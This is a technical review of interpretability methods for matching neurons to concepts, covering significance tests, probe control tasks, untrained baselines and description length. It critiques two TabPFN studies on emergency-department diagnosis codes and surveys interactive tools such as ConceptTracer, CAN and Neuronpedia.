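Each pair has a p-value for saliency and one for neuron selectivity, and both papers combine them into a single number. In the January paper, with N neurons and C concepts, the combined value for a neuron that ranks r-th for a concept and has neuron selectivity s is

p = 2NC × min[r/N, (1 − s)^(C − 1)], or 1 if this is larger

With C concepts, the probability that a given concept gets at least a share s of the total by chance is (1 − s)^(C − 1). With two concepts, the probability of a share of 0.8 or more is 0.2.

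The important part of the formula is the "min". Only the smaller p-value counts, however large the other one is. Consider two invented neurons in a network of 1,000, with 10 concepts:

| Rank for the concept | r/N | Neuron selectivity | (1 − s)⁹ | Combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300th | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0000005 | 0.01 |
| 1st | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 1 |

The neuron in the top row is significant even though 299 others have a stronger association with the concept, because it ranks even lower for every other concept. The neuron in the bottom row has the strongest association in the whole network but is not significant, since ranking first is never enough by itself, as explained earlier.

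The same thing happened in Knauer and Rodner's results for transport accidents. In one prediction task, the neuron with the highest possible surprisal, 7.74, had a neuron selectivity of 0.30 and a combined p-value of 1.00. In another task, a neuron in seventh place, with a surprisal of 5.80, had a neuron selectivity of 0.62 and a p-value of 0.0057. The paper's abstract describes "statistically significant saliency and selectivity", but the test supports significance only for selectivity.

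The April version removes one of these problems. Saliency is no longer a rank, so with enough shuffles its p-value can be as small as the data justify, and a pair can be significant for saliency alone. The other problem probably remains. Knauer and colleagues say they combine the two corrected p-values "using a Bonferroni correction" but give no formula. The usual formula doubles the smaller value, so a pair with p-values of 0.9 for saliency and 0.01 for neuron selectivity would have a combined value of 0.02 and count as significant.

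Such a test checks whether at least one of the two scores is higher than chance would produce. It is a reasonable first filter, but it can't justify calling a neuron both salient and selective. That claim requires both p-values to be below 0.05. ConceptTracer calculates the individual p-values as well as the combined one, so its users can apply the stricter rule.

### Control tasks

Saliency involves no training, so shuffling is enough to check whether a score came from chance. A probe is trained, so it can also score well by memorising its training examples. The usual safeguard is to test it on new examples, but this doesn't help if they repeat something from the training examples.

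Suppose a probe has to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. It could learn to recognise "rental" from the activations and memorise that "rental" is usually a noun. It would then do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occurred in the training sentences. The layer might represent only which word it has received, while the probe supplies all the grammar.

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this ability. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the real task's 45 tags, drawn so that common tags stayed common, and each word kept its tag in every context. The tags therefore have no connection with grammar, and a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and remembering its tag. A probe's accuracy cannot be much higher than the share of test words that also occurred in training.

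They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with almost 40,000 hand-labelled English sentences:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

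All four probes do about equally well on the real task, so accuracy alone is no reason to prefer one. But the probe with 1,000 hidden neurons can learn an arbitrary tag for almost every word, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what the layer represents. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons barely lowers accuracy but makes the probe much less able to memorise tags. Training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights also helped. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, generally did not help.

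The probes also made different mistakes. The larger one often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, an error the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe detected separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, then combined them into a category that the layer itself did not assign.

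However, a more complex probe is sometimes worth having. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for the simplest one. But it scored 93.0% on the matching control task, in which each word was randomly assigned to point to itself, the first word or the last, so its probe selectivity was −0.7. The extra accuracy may reflect structure that the simple probe can't extract or the probe's ability to memorise, and we can't tell which from these two numbers.

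Probe selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy for parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher probe selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify the word there and use a memorised label.

The random labels in a control task have to follow something that recurs in the data. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs. If every *occurrence* of a word had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences. Control accuracy would be at chance, and even a probe that worked entirely from memory would appear highly selective. For hospital records, each type of main complaint could be given its own random label, shared by all patients with that complaint.

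### Untrained networks as a baseline

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence against this in *Probing via Prompting*. They turned the task into a question for the language model GPT-2 instead of attaching a classifier to the activations. The model receives the sentence followed by the word being asked about, and its prediction of the next symbol counts as the answer. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only a prefix, a list of artificial tokens placed before the sentence to prompt the right kind of answer.

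They compared this prefix with two ordinary probes, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights reset to random values:

| Method | Parts of speech, trained | Parts of speech, random | Control task, trained | Control task, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layer | 94.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 38.8% | 48.8% | 35.8% |
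| Most common tag | 12.6% | 12.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

On the random network, the prefix does barely better than always naming the most common tag, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. It is the best of the three methods by this standard but the worst by Hewitt and Liang's, with a probe selectivity of 19.8, compared with 24.4 and 40.8 for the other two.

The last two columns explain the contradiction. All three methods do much worse on the control task when the network is random, so control accuracy can't depend only on the probe. It also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the activations, and training makes that easier. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers had already suggested this. A difference in probe selectivity between two layers or networks may therefore reflect the networks as much as the probes.

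But the prefix might still learn the task in a trained network, despite its poor score on the random one. A prefix changes what the network computes, whereas an ordinary probe only reads the result. A trained network has a great deal of useful computation for the prefix to draw on, and a random one has almost none. Li and colleagues consider a similar explanation and acknowledge that their method still has parameters that might learn the task. Each baseline misses something, so it makes sense to report both.

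An "untrained" network may still contain trained parts. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe reached 96.3% for parts of speech on a version of ELMo that kept the trained representations of individual words and randomised only the part that combines them with their context. This was almost as high as the score on ELMo itself. Li and colleagues randomised everything, and their probes scored below 50%. The two studies also used different models and data, but the comparison suggests that much of the 96.3% came from the trained word representations. Measuring the full effect of training therefore requires a fully random network, because a partly random one shows only what learning about context adds.

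Context made a clear difference for grammatical dependencies, where the simplest probe reached 79.9% on the partly random network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer. For parts of speech, the accuracies were almost equal, but probe selectivity was 20.6 on the partly random network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer. Similar accuracy on a random network therefore does not prove that the trained network learned nothing about the concept from training.

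### How many bits do the labels cost?

Every probe gives a lower bound on how much information a layer contains about a concept. The bound is the entropy of the labels minus the probe's average cross-entropy loss on new data, both measured in bits. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound, so there is no reason to avoid complex probes if the goal is only to measure the amount of information. But how accessible the information is matters more than how much there is, as with the photograph of the lion and the printout of its bytes.

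Description-length probing measures how *easily* a probe can extract the concept. The method, which Barez and colleagues credit to Voita and Titov (2020), rewards a probe for accuracy and penalises it for complexity. A concept counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

One way to calculate a description length is to imagine two people who both have the activations for 1,000 texts. Only one of them has the labels, half of which are "yes", and has to send them to the other. Sending the labels without using the activations takes 1,000 bits. The sender can use fewer bits by sending the first 100 labels as they are, so that both people can train the same probe on them. The sender then only has to correct the probe's predictions for the next batch, after which both retrain, and so on. If the probe gave the correct label a probability q, sending that label takes −log₂ q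 bits, which is 0.15 bits when q is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when q is 0.1.

Suppose that two layers lead to equally accurate probes in the end. With layer 1, the probe is good from the start, and every label after the first 100 costs 0.2 bits on average. With layer 2, labels 101 to 500 cost 0.8 bits each, and only then does the cost fall to 0.2:

- layer 1: 100 + 900 × 0.2 = 280 bits
- layer 2: 100 + 400 × 0.8 + 500 × 0.2 = 520 bits

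Description length can distinguish the two layers even though final accuracy can't. Memorising also makes the description longer, because the sender has to use bits to transmit each word's tag before the probe can learn it. This fits an earlier result by Zhang and Bowman, which Hewitt and Liang summarise. With plenty of training data, probes identified parts of speech almost equally well in trained and untrained networks, but with less data the trained networks were significantly better.

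Measuring description length reduces the need to pick one probe size by hand, but the result still depends on the type of probe and how one counts its complexity, as well as on the layer.

### Two controls for the same probe

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows how much the choice of control matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas studied two language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 25 reasoning tasks. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it produces a list of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. They copied these states, one at a time, into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled a state "recovering" if the second run then gave the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't.

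A linear probe predicted this label from the hidden state. States from the same chain of reasoning resemble one another, so all the states from one question were put in either the training data or the test data. The average AUC over the 25 tasks was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

There was an obvious alternative explanation. States from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe might simply estimate how far along the chain a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained control probes on two kinds of altered labels:

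- *Origin control.* All states at the same position in the chain get the same random label. A probe can succeed only by working out the position and memorising its label, as with Hewitt and Liang's words.
- *Within-position control.* The real labels stay at their position, but the states at that position exchange them at random. Each position keeps its true success rate, so a probe can succeed only by learning how that rate changes along the chain.

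Here probe selectivity is the real probe's AUC minus the control probe's:

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Probe selectivity (origin) | Probe selectivity (within-position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

The within-position control tests the suspicion more directly. The actual trend along the chain raises the score only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so it explains very little of the real probe's score. The origin control shows that a probe can decode positions somewhat better than that trend requires.

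For one task, questions about causes and intentions, the two controls gave conflicting results. Qwen's probe had an AUC of 0.52, and its probe selectivity was −0.02 against the origin control but 0.04 against the within-position control. Mehrafarin and Konstas note that within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes in their main analysis, but this probe's AUC varied by about 0.05 between parts of the data. It is best to treat this as a null result.

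Neither control rules out that the probe is only recognising easy questions. More states will recover the answer on an easy question than on a hard one. The within-position control removes this pattern because it mixes labels from different questions, so a probe that had learned only the signs of an easy question would still beat it. Shuffling labels only among the states of each question would preserve that question's success rate, and a control probe trained on those labels would show how well a probe can score from such signs alone.

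## What was found when these measures were applied to a medical prediction model?

Knauer and Rodner first applied their measures to TabPFN in January 2026, and Knauer and colleagues did so again in April with ConceptTracer. Both studies used the same hospital data and the same four prediction tasks, but the highest-ranked diagnoses differed.

### A network that takes a table as its input

TabPFN's developers trained the network in advance on artificial tables, which they generated from random systems of cause and effect. Its weights then stay fixed, whereas an ordinary prediction model learns from patients' records by adjusting its weights. A user gives TabPFN a table of past patients with known outcomes and new patients with unknown outcomes, and it predicts the unknown outcomes in a single pass. Researchers call this in-context learning.

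A neuron in TabPFN can therefore track heart failure only through how the fixed weights process a particular table. If the table changes, the same neuron may track something else.

TabPFN computes a separate list of activations for each column, or small group of columns, in every row. In April, Knauer and colleagues scored the outcome column's list, which has 192 values at each layer.

### Emergency patients and their diagnosis codes

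The records come from the emergency department of a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking emergency department prediction models with machine learning*, turned them into a standard benchmark. Knauer and colleagues used 64 input columns, which cover age, vital signs, the main complaint, earlier visits and existing conditions. The tasks were to predict whether a patient would

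- die in hospital (0.9% of visits in the full benchmark),
- move to intensive care within 12 hours (5.6%),
- do either of these, called a critical outcome (5.9%), or
- be admitted to hospital (47%).

TabPFN's AUC on test patients ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 in January and from 0.79 to 0.85 in April.

The concepts were codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) at three levels of detail. For example, "I" stands for all circulatory diseases and "I50" for heart failure. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) explain in *MIMIC-IV-ED*, the description of the database, that trained coders assign the emergency department's codes for billing after the patient has left, and that each visit gets at most nine. A missing code is therefore weak evidence that the patient did not have the disease.

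Both studies excluded visits without codes, which removed most of the data. The benchmark's training portion contains 3,295 deaths. January's training sample for the mortality task had 512 visits after the researchers removed some of the survivors, so it is very unlikely to have included more than 256 deaths.

### The leading neurons and diagnoses

Both studies looked for pairs of neuron and concept that no other pair beat on both saliency and neuron selectivity. In January, Knauer and Rodner then picked one best pair per task by rescaling the two scores to a common range and adding them. For April, the table lists all the concepts among the unbeaten pairs:

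| Task | Best pair in January | Neuron selectivity | Corrected p-value | Leading concepts in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Neuron 113, layer 12: congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 | Mental disorders, depressive episode |
| Hospital admission | Neuron 49, layer 8: transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 | Mental disorders, depressive episode, heart failure |
| Death in hospital | Neuron 78, layer 9: transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 | Cancers, obesity, fluid and electrolyte disorders, circulatory diseases |
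| Critical outcome | Neuron 62, layer 1: transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 | Mental disorders, depressive episode |

In January, the best pair was significant in two of the four tasks. In April, at most 46 of 4,608 neurons (fewer than 1%) were significant.

About 94% of critical outcomes are transfers to intensive care, so the intensive care and critical outcome tasks should give nearly the same results. In April, the two tasks had the same leading concepts. In January, however, their best pairs involved different diagnoses and layers at opposite ends of the network, and one neuron selectivity was more than twice the other. The January ranking therefore seems unstable.

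Knauer and Rodner suggest that death was not significant because it depends on several interacting factors rather than on single diagnoses. A simpler explanation is the size of the correction for multiple tests. The published p-values fit a correction for all 6,947 codes at the three levels, while each neuron's selectivity seems to cover only the 24 broad codes. If the researchers had searched and corrected for only those 24, the p-value for death would have been about 0.003 instead of 0.89. The larger correction was appropriate because they searched all three levels, but we can conclude little about death from the lack of significance.

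### How a neuron can look selective by accident

Neuron 113 had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations, ranking it fifth among 2,304 neurons. Its neuron selectivity was 0.73, so its surprisals for the other 23 broad codes must add up to only about 2.3. That is an average of 0.1 each, which corresponds to a rank of about 2,090. The most selective neuron in the January study was therefore among the least informative about nearly every other diagnosis.

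This could easily happen by chance, because some neurons are informative about many diagnoses and others about almost none. In an extreme case, 23 codes would rank all the neurons in the same order, while the last code, unrelated to the network, would rank them at random. There would then be a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the last code's top five neurons was in the bottom tenth for the others. Such a neuron would have a neuron selectivity of at least 0.72, and the January test would give it a p-value below 0.00001, because the test assumes that the ranks for different codes are independent.

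Real rankings will be less extreme, so neuron 113 may still have a genuine link to congenital malformations, but its tiny p-value is not good evidence of that.

The result for transport accidents is also puzzling. Knauer and Rodner speculate that neuron 49 may encode signs of a chest injury, since its activations among accident patients were related to oxygen saturation and the urgency assigned on arrival. But the activations were also related to the number of hospital stays in the past three months, which has little to do with transport accidents.

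A mix-up of codes might explain this. According to Johnson and colleagues, the database contains codes from both the ninth and the tenth revision of the ICD. A code starting with V means a transport accident only in the tenth. In the ninth, V codes cover things like a history of cancer or long-term use of a drug. Neither TabPFN paper mentions the older codes. Most of the older codes start with a digit, so a total of only 24 broad codes suggests the researchers excluded them. But if some of the older V codes were left in, "transport accidents" would partly mean "long medical history". Checking the revision listed next to each code would show whether this happened.

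### Why did the leading concepts change?

The April study changed almost everything except the source of the data:

| | January | April |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN software version | 2.0.9 | 6.3.2 |
| Layers × neurons | 12 × 192 | 24 × 192 |
| Measure of saliency | Surprisal, based on ranks | Normalised mutual information |
| Significance test | Formula that assumes independence | Shuffled labels |
| Narrow, middle and broad codes | 5,684, 1,239 and 24 | 354, 282 and 24 |
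| Training visits per task | 512 to 10,000 | 352 to 7,512 |

There are fewer codes in April because Knauer and colleagues dropped every code with fewer than 100 cases. They also removed training patients who appeared in the test set.

The papers don't isolate the cause of the change. The removal of rare codes is an unlikely cause, because transport accidents and congenital malformations are broad codes, and all 24 broad codes seem to have survived it. The new measure is a more plausible cause, because the January ranks did not reflect how strong an association was. The new network could also be the cause, since neuron 113 in one version has no particular connection with neuron 113 in another. Applying the April measure to the January activations would separate these two explanations.

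### What did the sparse probes miss?

Both studies compared the search over all pairs with two kinds of sparse probe, each of which picks one neuron per diagnosis. The first fits one logistic regression to all the neurons and keeps the neuron that contributes most to its predictions, measured by SHAP values, which use a method from game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. The second fits a separate logistic regression to each neuron and keeps the neuron that best predicts the diagnosis.

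In April, the probes recovered only some of the leading pairs and "missed the most selective pairs". Knauer and colleagues conclude that finding these pairs requires an exhaustive search. This is almost true by definition, because the search ranks every pair by saliency and neuron selectivity. The probes yield only a small subset of the same pairs, so they can at best match the search on those two scores.

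Suppose one neuron has a saliency of 0.26 for heart failure and a total of 0.24 for other diagnoses, while a second has 0.20 and 0.05. Their neuron selectivities for heart failure are 0.52 and 0.80. A probe trained to predict heart failure will normally select the first neuron, because its training doesn't penalise responses to other diagnoses. The probe can therefore miss the more selective neuron even when it works as intended.

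The comparison shows that the neuron that best predicts a diagnosis on its own is often not the one most specific to it. To show whether probes are worse at finding neurons that predict diagnoses, the comparison would have needed a measure that neither method optimises directly, such as how well each chosen neuron identifies the diagnosis in new patients.

### Diagnosis or input column?

Knauer and colleagues describe two neurons from April in more detail. It is hard to tell whether these neurons follow diagnoses, because some of TabPFN's inputs are summaries of diagnosis codes. Xie and colleagues converted the codes from each patient's hospital admissions within a period such as five years into the categories of two standard lists of existing conditions, the Charlson and Elixhauser indices.

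The four middle-level codes that led in April were obesity, fluid and electrolyte disorders, depression and heart failure, and the Elixhauser index has a category for each. Someone with heart failure at an earlier admission probably still has it, so a neuron that only copied the heart failure column would have a high saliency for the diagnosis. The overlap could be even closer, since Knauer and colleagues don't specify whether their labels come from the emergency visit or from hospital admissions.

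The neuron mentioned earlier, neuron 162 in layer 0, has a saliency 0.12 higher for fluid and electrolyte disorders (code E87) than for volume depletion (E86). Both codes belong to the same input column, so Knauer and colleagues consider the difference consistent with the network separating conditions that the column combines.

However, a neuron that only copies the column could produce such a difference if one code is more common. Take 1,000 invented visits, with the column set to 1 in 200 of them. The saliencies here use the mean of the two entropies as the normaliser:

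| Code | Visits with the code | Of these, column set to 1 | Saliency of a neuron that copies the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| E87 | 200 | 160 | 0.48 |
| E86 | 50 | 40 | 0.13 |

The column is 1 for 80% of the visits with either code, and the neuron does not distinguish between them, yet the saliencies differ by 0.35. One could rule out this effect by scoring the neuron only on visits where the column is 1. A neuron that copies the column has the same value for all of these visits, so its saliency for both codes would drop to zero.

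Neuron 145 in layer 22 responds to the broad code for circulatory diseases. Among patients with that code, cardiac arrhythmias and hypertension were two of the four inputs most closely related to the neuron's activations. Knauer and colleagues consider this consistent with the network combining related inputs into a broader concept.

That may be right, but the ranking covers only patients with a circulatory disease, so it shows what the neuron varies with among them, not what distinguishes them from everyone else. A neuron that tracked general frailty might also be related to arrhythmias and hypertension.

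Any information TabPFN has about a new patient's diagnosis must come from its inputs, so it matters whether a neuron matches the diagnosis better than any single input column does. Neither study includes this comparison, which could be made by computing saliency scores for the 64 columns as well as the neurons. If the arrhythmia column alone scored higher for circulatory diseases than neuron 145, there would be little reason to think the network had formed the concept.

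A neuron's activity might also depend on the outcome. The rows of past patients contain their known outcomes, so a neuron in the outcome column could distinguish patients who died from those who survived. Because cancer patients die more often than most, that neuron could appear selective for cancer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) avoided this problem by probing only rows whose outcomes the network had to predict. Knauer and colleagues don't say which rows they used. Even in rows without a known outcome, a neuron in a late layer may reflect the predicted risk rather than any diagnosis. Shuffling the labels only among patients with the same outcome, and then only among those with a similar predicted risk, would test both possibilities.

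The studies also lack an untrained network for comparison. This matters most for neuron 162, since even random weights could pass an input column on to the first layer. The researchers did not test whether changing a neuron's activation would change the prediction.

### Other studies of TabPFN

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to read from TabPFN's activations which variables in an artificial dataset influenced which others. The decoder did better with the trained network than with a randomly initialised one, so training did put useful information in the activations. It did best with layers 4 to 6 of 12. But the decoder had 3.6 million adjustable parameters, and its design affected the results about as much as training TabPFN did, so much of the performance may come from the decoder.

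In both of Knauer's studies, leading pairs appeared in early, middle and late layers, which the researchers take as a sign that concepts may have no preferred layer. Results from Rezaei Balef and colleagues make this less surprising. In six networks for tabular data, including the two generations of TabPFN in question, they found that a probe trained on one layer worked better on later layers than on earlier ones. Later layers apparently keep what earlier ones contain and add to it, so a concept already close to an input column could turn up in almost any layer.

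The predicted outcome is much easier to locate in the network. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested TabPFN v2, the generation used in January, on 49 datasets. The average accuracy of linear probes for the outcome rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9. At layer 9, the network behaves as if it takes a vote among the past cases most similar to the new one. When the researchers made it weight all past cases equally at that layer, its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common outcome. For a medical table, this suggests that similarity between patients matters at least as much as whether any neuron represents a diagnosis.

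There is also some evidence that TabPFN represents the same quantity differently in different tables. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave it many artificial datasets, each with its own coefficients α and β in the formula αx + βy. Probes failed to recover the coefficients when each dataset was a separate input table, but succeeded when the researchers merged the datasets into one table with an extra column to tell them apart. The successful probes may only have recognised which dataset a row came from, as the researchers acknowledge, and the two set-ups also gave the probes different amounts of input. Still, neuron 145 may not follow circulatory diseases in another hospital's table, or even in a fresh sample from this one. Repeating the April analysis on several random samples would be an easy first check.

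Interventions raise a similar doubt, because a component can be highly selective in what it responds to and still make little difference to the prediction. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) described the January result as "correlational evidence" and intervened on TabPFN-2.5 directly by switching off its attention heads, which control what parts of the table the network combines. On a simple arithmetic task, two heads in the first layer were about equally narrow in their focus on particular columns. Switching off one had the largest effect of any head in the network, while switching off the other had almost none.

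They also tried to steer the network by adding a fixed direction to its activations, but a direction calculated from one set of rows brought almost no improvement on another. They attribute this to TabPFN representing a task through attention patterns that depend on the table, which leaves no stable direction to add. They tested this on only one task and call the finding preliminary.

Changing the model's attention has worked better. Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering*, biased TabPFN v2's attention towards variables that a causal graph linked to the outcome. On artificial data whose distribution changed between training and testing, this raised the AUC by 0.011 on average, while a random graph brought no gain. The improvement is small, but it fits the idea that much of what TabPFN computes about a table lies in how it combines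 rows and columns, which scores for single neurons don't measure.

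## What do interactive tools let an analyst see, and do they help?

The April search of TabPFN produced scores for about 3 million neuron-concept pairs, too many to read through. Knauer and colleagues therefore built ConceptTracer as a dashboard where an analyst can filter the pairs and look at one layer, neuron or diagnosis at a time. Similar tools exist for image classifiers and language models, and some of their developers have tested them on users.

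### A session in ConceptTracer

The user supplies a dataset, a neural network, a function that extracts the network's activations, and labels for the concepts. The dashboard works the same way whatever the network's architecture. ConceptTracer calculates saliency, neuron selectivity and p-values for every pair, and the user can then choose between four views:

- The *network view* covers all neurons and all concepts.
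- The *layer view* covers all concepts, but only the neurons in one or more selected layers.
- The *neuron view* covers one neuron's scores for all concepts.
- The *concept view*, which opens from a search box, covers one concept and the neurons in the whole network or in selected layers.

Switching between views can prevent mistakes. Suppose an analyst searches for heart failure in the concept view and finds the neuron from the earlier example, with a saliency of 0.264. It looks like a heart failure neuron. But the neuron view also shows a saliency of 0.204 for circulatory disease, which is a good reason to run a restricted shuffle before naming the neuron. None of the four views shows individual patients, so the analyst would have to go back to the data to find out that 10 of the neuron's 40 firings are for patients without heart failure.

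By default, the dashboard shows only scores that are significant at the 0.05 level. This removes most of the clutter but makes datasets hard to compare, because, as calculated earlier, a pair needs a much higher saliency to be significant with 352 patients than with 7,512. A diagnosis could therefore have many visible neurons in the hospital admission task and none in the mortality task, even if the associations were equally strong in both.

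### The Pareto front and the knee point

One panel in ConceptTracer plots saliency against neuron selectivity and highlights the top pairs. It also marks the Pareto front, the pairs that no other pair beats on both scores. The tool picks out one pair on the front, the knee point, as the most salient and selective. To find it, the tool rescales each score to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest, then takes the pair with the highest sum.

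Take three invented pairs, P, Q and R. P has the highest saliency, R has the highest neuron selectivity, and Q is in between on both, so all three are on the front. For Q, the rescaled saliency is (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20) = 0.5 and the rescaled neuron selectivity is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.6, which gives a sum of 1.1. The table also includes a fourth pair, S, which is worse than both Q and R on both scores:

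| Pair | Saliency | Neuron selectivity | Sum without rescaling | Sum, rescaled over P, Q and R | Sum, rescaled over all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Q | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.57 | **1.10** | 1.27 |
| R | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | **1.33** |
| S | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | – | 0.25 |

Each way of adding up the scores gives a different winner. Without rescaling, P wins because saliencies vary more than neuron selectivities in this example. Rescaling over the three pairs on the front makes Q the knee point. Including S in the rescaling makes R the knee point, even though nobody would choose S. S changes the result only because it extends the range of saliencies down to 0.05, which makes R's low saliency look less bad.

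Knauer and colleagues don't specify whether the range covers all the displayed pairs or only the front. If it covers all of them, a stricter significance filter could hide S and move the knee point from R to Q. If it covers only the front, each of the two end pairs always has a sum of exactly 1, so a front with only two pairs produces a tie.

The Pareto front is more robust than the knee point because it depends only on the order of values along each axis, so stretching an axis or taking logarithms doesn't change it. It is better to read the whole front and treat the knee point as a suggested starting place. Broad and narrow concepts should still have separate plots, since their neuron selectivities aren't directly comparable.

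### Other tools and the questions they answer

ConceptTracer starts from labelled concepts and looks for neurons. Other tools start elsewhere:

- Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, help non-experts to find out which visual concepts influence an image classifier's decisions.
- Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, let users look for influential directions without defining a concept first.
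- CAN, by Li and colleagues, shows how the neurons of two image models differ in the concepts they detect.
- Neuronpedia is a website for looking up what the SAE features of a language model respond to.
- Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, start from a concept that the user types in and look for matching SAE features.
- Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, in *ChannelExplorer* (2026), show in which layers an image model separates classes and in which it confuses them.

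| Tool | Input | Unit shown | Score | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptExplainer | Image classifier and labelled images | Group of similar image patches | Average TCAV score | Compare classes, open single images, write notes on concepts |
| Janik and Sankaran's demo | Image classifier and labelled images | Direction in activation space | Sensitivity of the output | Turn an arrow and watch the points change colour |
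| CAN | Two image models, images and a list of words | Neuron | Weighted pointwise mutual information | Select a word or a group of neurons |
| Neuronpedia | Language model with trained SAEs | SAE feature | Activation on each token | Browse example texts and descriptions |
| ConceptViz | Typed description of a concept | SAE feature | Similarity between the query and the feature's description | Refine the query, test new sentences, steer the model |
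| ChannelExplorer | Image model and groups of images | Channel (one activation map) | Strength of response, overlap between images | Move from the dataset to a layer to a channel |

ConceptExplainer needs no concept labels. It cuts 50 images of each class into segments of three sizes and groups segments with similar activations into ten candidate concepts. It then trains 20 CAVs for each candidate and removes those whose TCAV scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. For 143 ImageNet classes, this produced 1,211 concepts, which the tool sorts into clusters and displays on a map. Users name the clusters themselves by looking at the segments and deciding, for instance, that those from zebra and lionfish images both show stripes.

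Janik and Sankaran's demo reduces the activations to two dimensions and plots each image as a point. The user turns an arrow, and each point in the selected class becomes blue if a small step in the arrow's direction would raise the class score and red if it would lower it. For the class "flagpole", an arrow that turned the points blue led to pictures of masts and bridge pillars. But the layer has 190,608 activations per image, and the first plotted dimension accounts for less than 2% of their variance. The two together therefore account for less than 4%, so images that look close together in the plot may be far apart in the network. Janik and Sankaran acknowledge the problem and suggest showing more dimensions or using smaller networks.

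They also propose a statistical search that tries many random directions and limits the expected share of false discoveries among those it selects. They tested it separately on 2,000 simulated points in three classes, using a network with 20 hidden neurons. The directions it selected from 500 random ones generally fitted the boundaries between the classes. This is encouraging, but a few hundred random directions are much less likely to come close to any particular concept in a layer with 190,608 activations.

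CAN arranges its concept words in a hierarchy, from "entity" down to individual dog breeds. In one case study, its developers trained one network on 550 classes of artificial objects and another on 450 classes of natural ones. Both had neurons that responded to underwater scenes. In the first network, the best-matching words for these neurons included "snorkel" and "oxygen mask". In the second, they were names of sea creatures, such as anemone fish and sea slugs.

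ConceptViz works with Gemma-2-2B, whose 26 layers each have an SAE with 16,384 features, or about 426,000 features in total. It takes a short description of each feature from Neuronpedia. A language model wrote these descriptions from the texts that activated each feature most, and for most features nobody has read those texts. When a user types "plant", the tool ranks features by how closely their descriptions match the query in meaning. This first ranking doesn't measure activations, so even a feature that responds perfectly to plants stays hidden if its description is bad. The tool uses activations later, when the user examines a feature's example texts, tries new sentences or steers the model.

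To measure the overlap between two images, ChannelExplorer selects each image's most active channels in a layer, then divides the number selected for both images by the number selected for at least one of them. In one example, two images shared 193 of 1,364 channels, an overlap of 0.14. If images of two shark species overlap as much as images of one species do, the layer probably doesn't separate the species well.

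### Is Neuronpedia the only comparable application?

Knauer and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, Neuronpedia is the only application besides ConceptTracer for interactively exploring and visualising neural representations. They say Neuronpedia focuses on SAE features and on concepts found without labels, whereas ConceptTracer scores the network's own neurons against predefined concepts.

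The first claim is too broad. ConceptExplainer, CAN and ConceptViz are all earlier interactive tools for exploring what a network represents. ConceptExplainer's paper describes another, NeuroCartography, which groups neurons that respond to the same images. CAN is the most similar to ConceptTracer, since both use measures from information theory to score individual neurons against a list of concepts chosen in advance.

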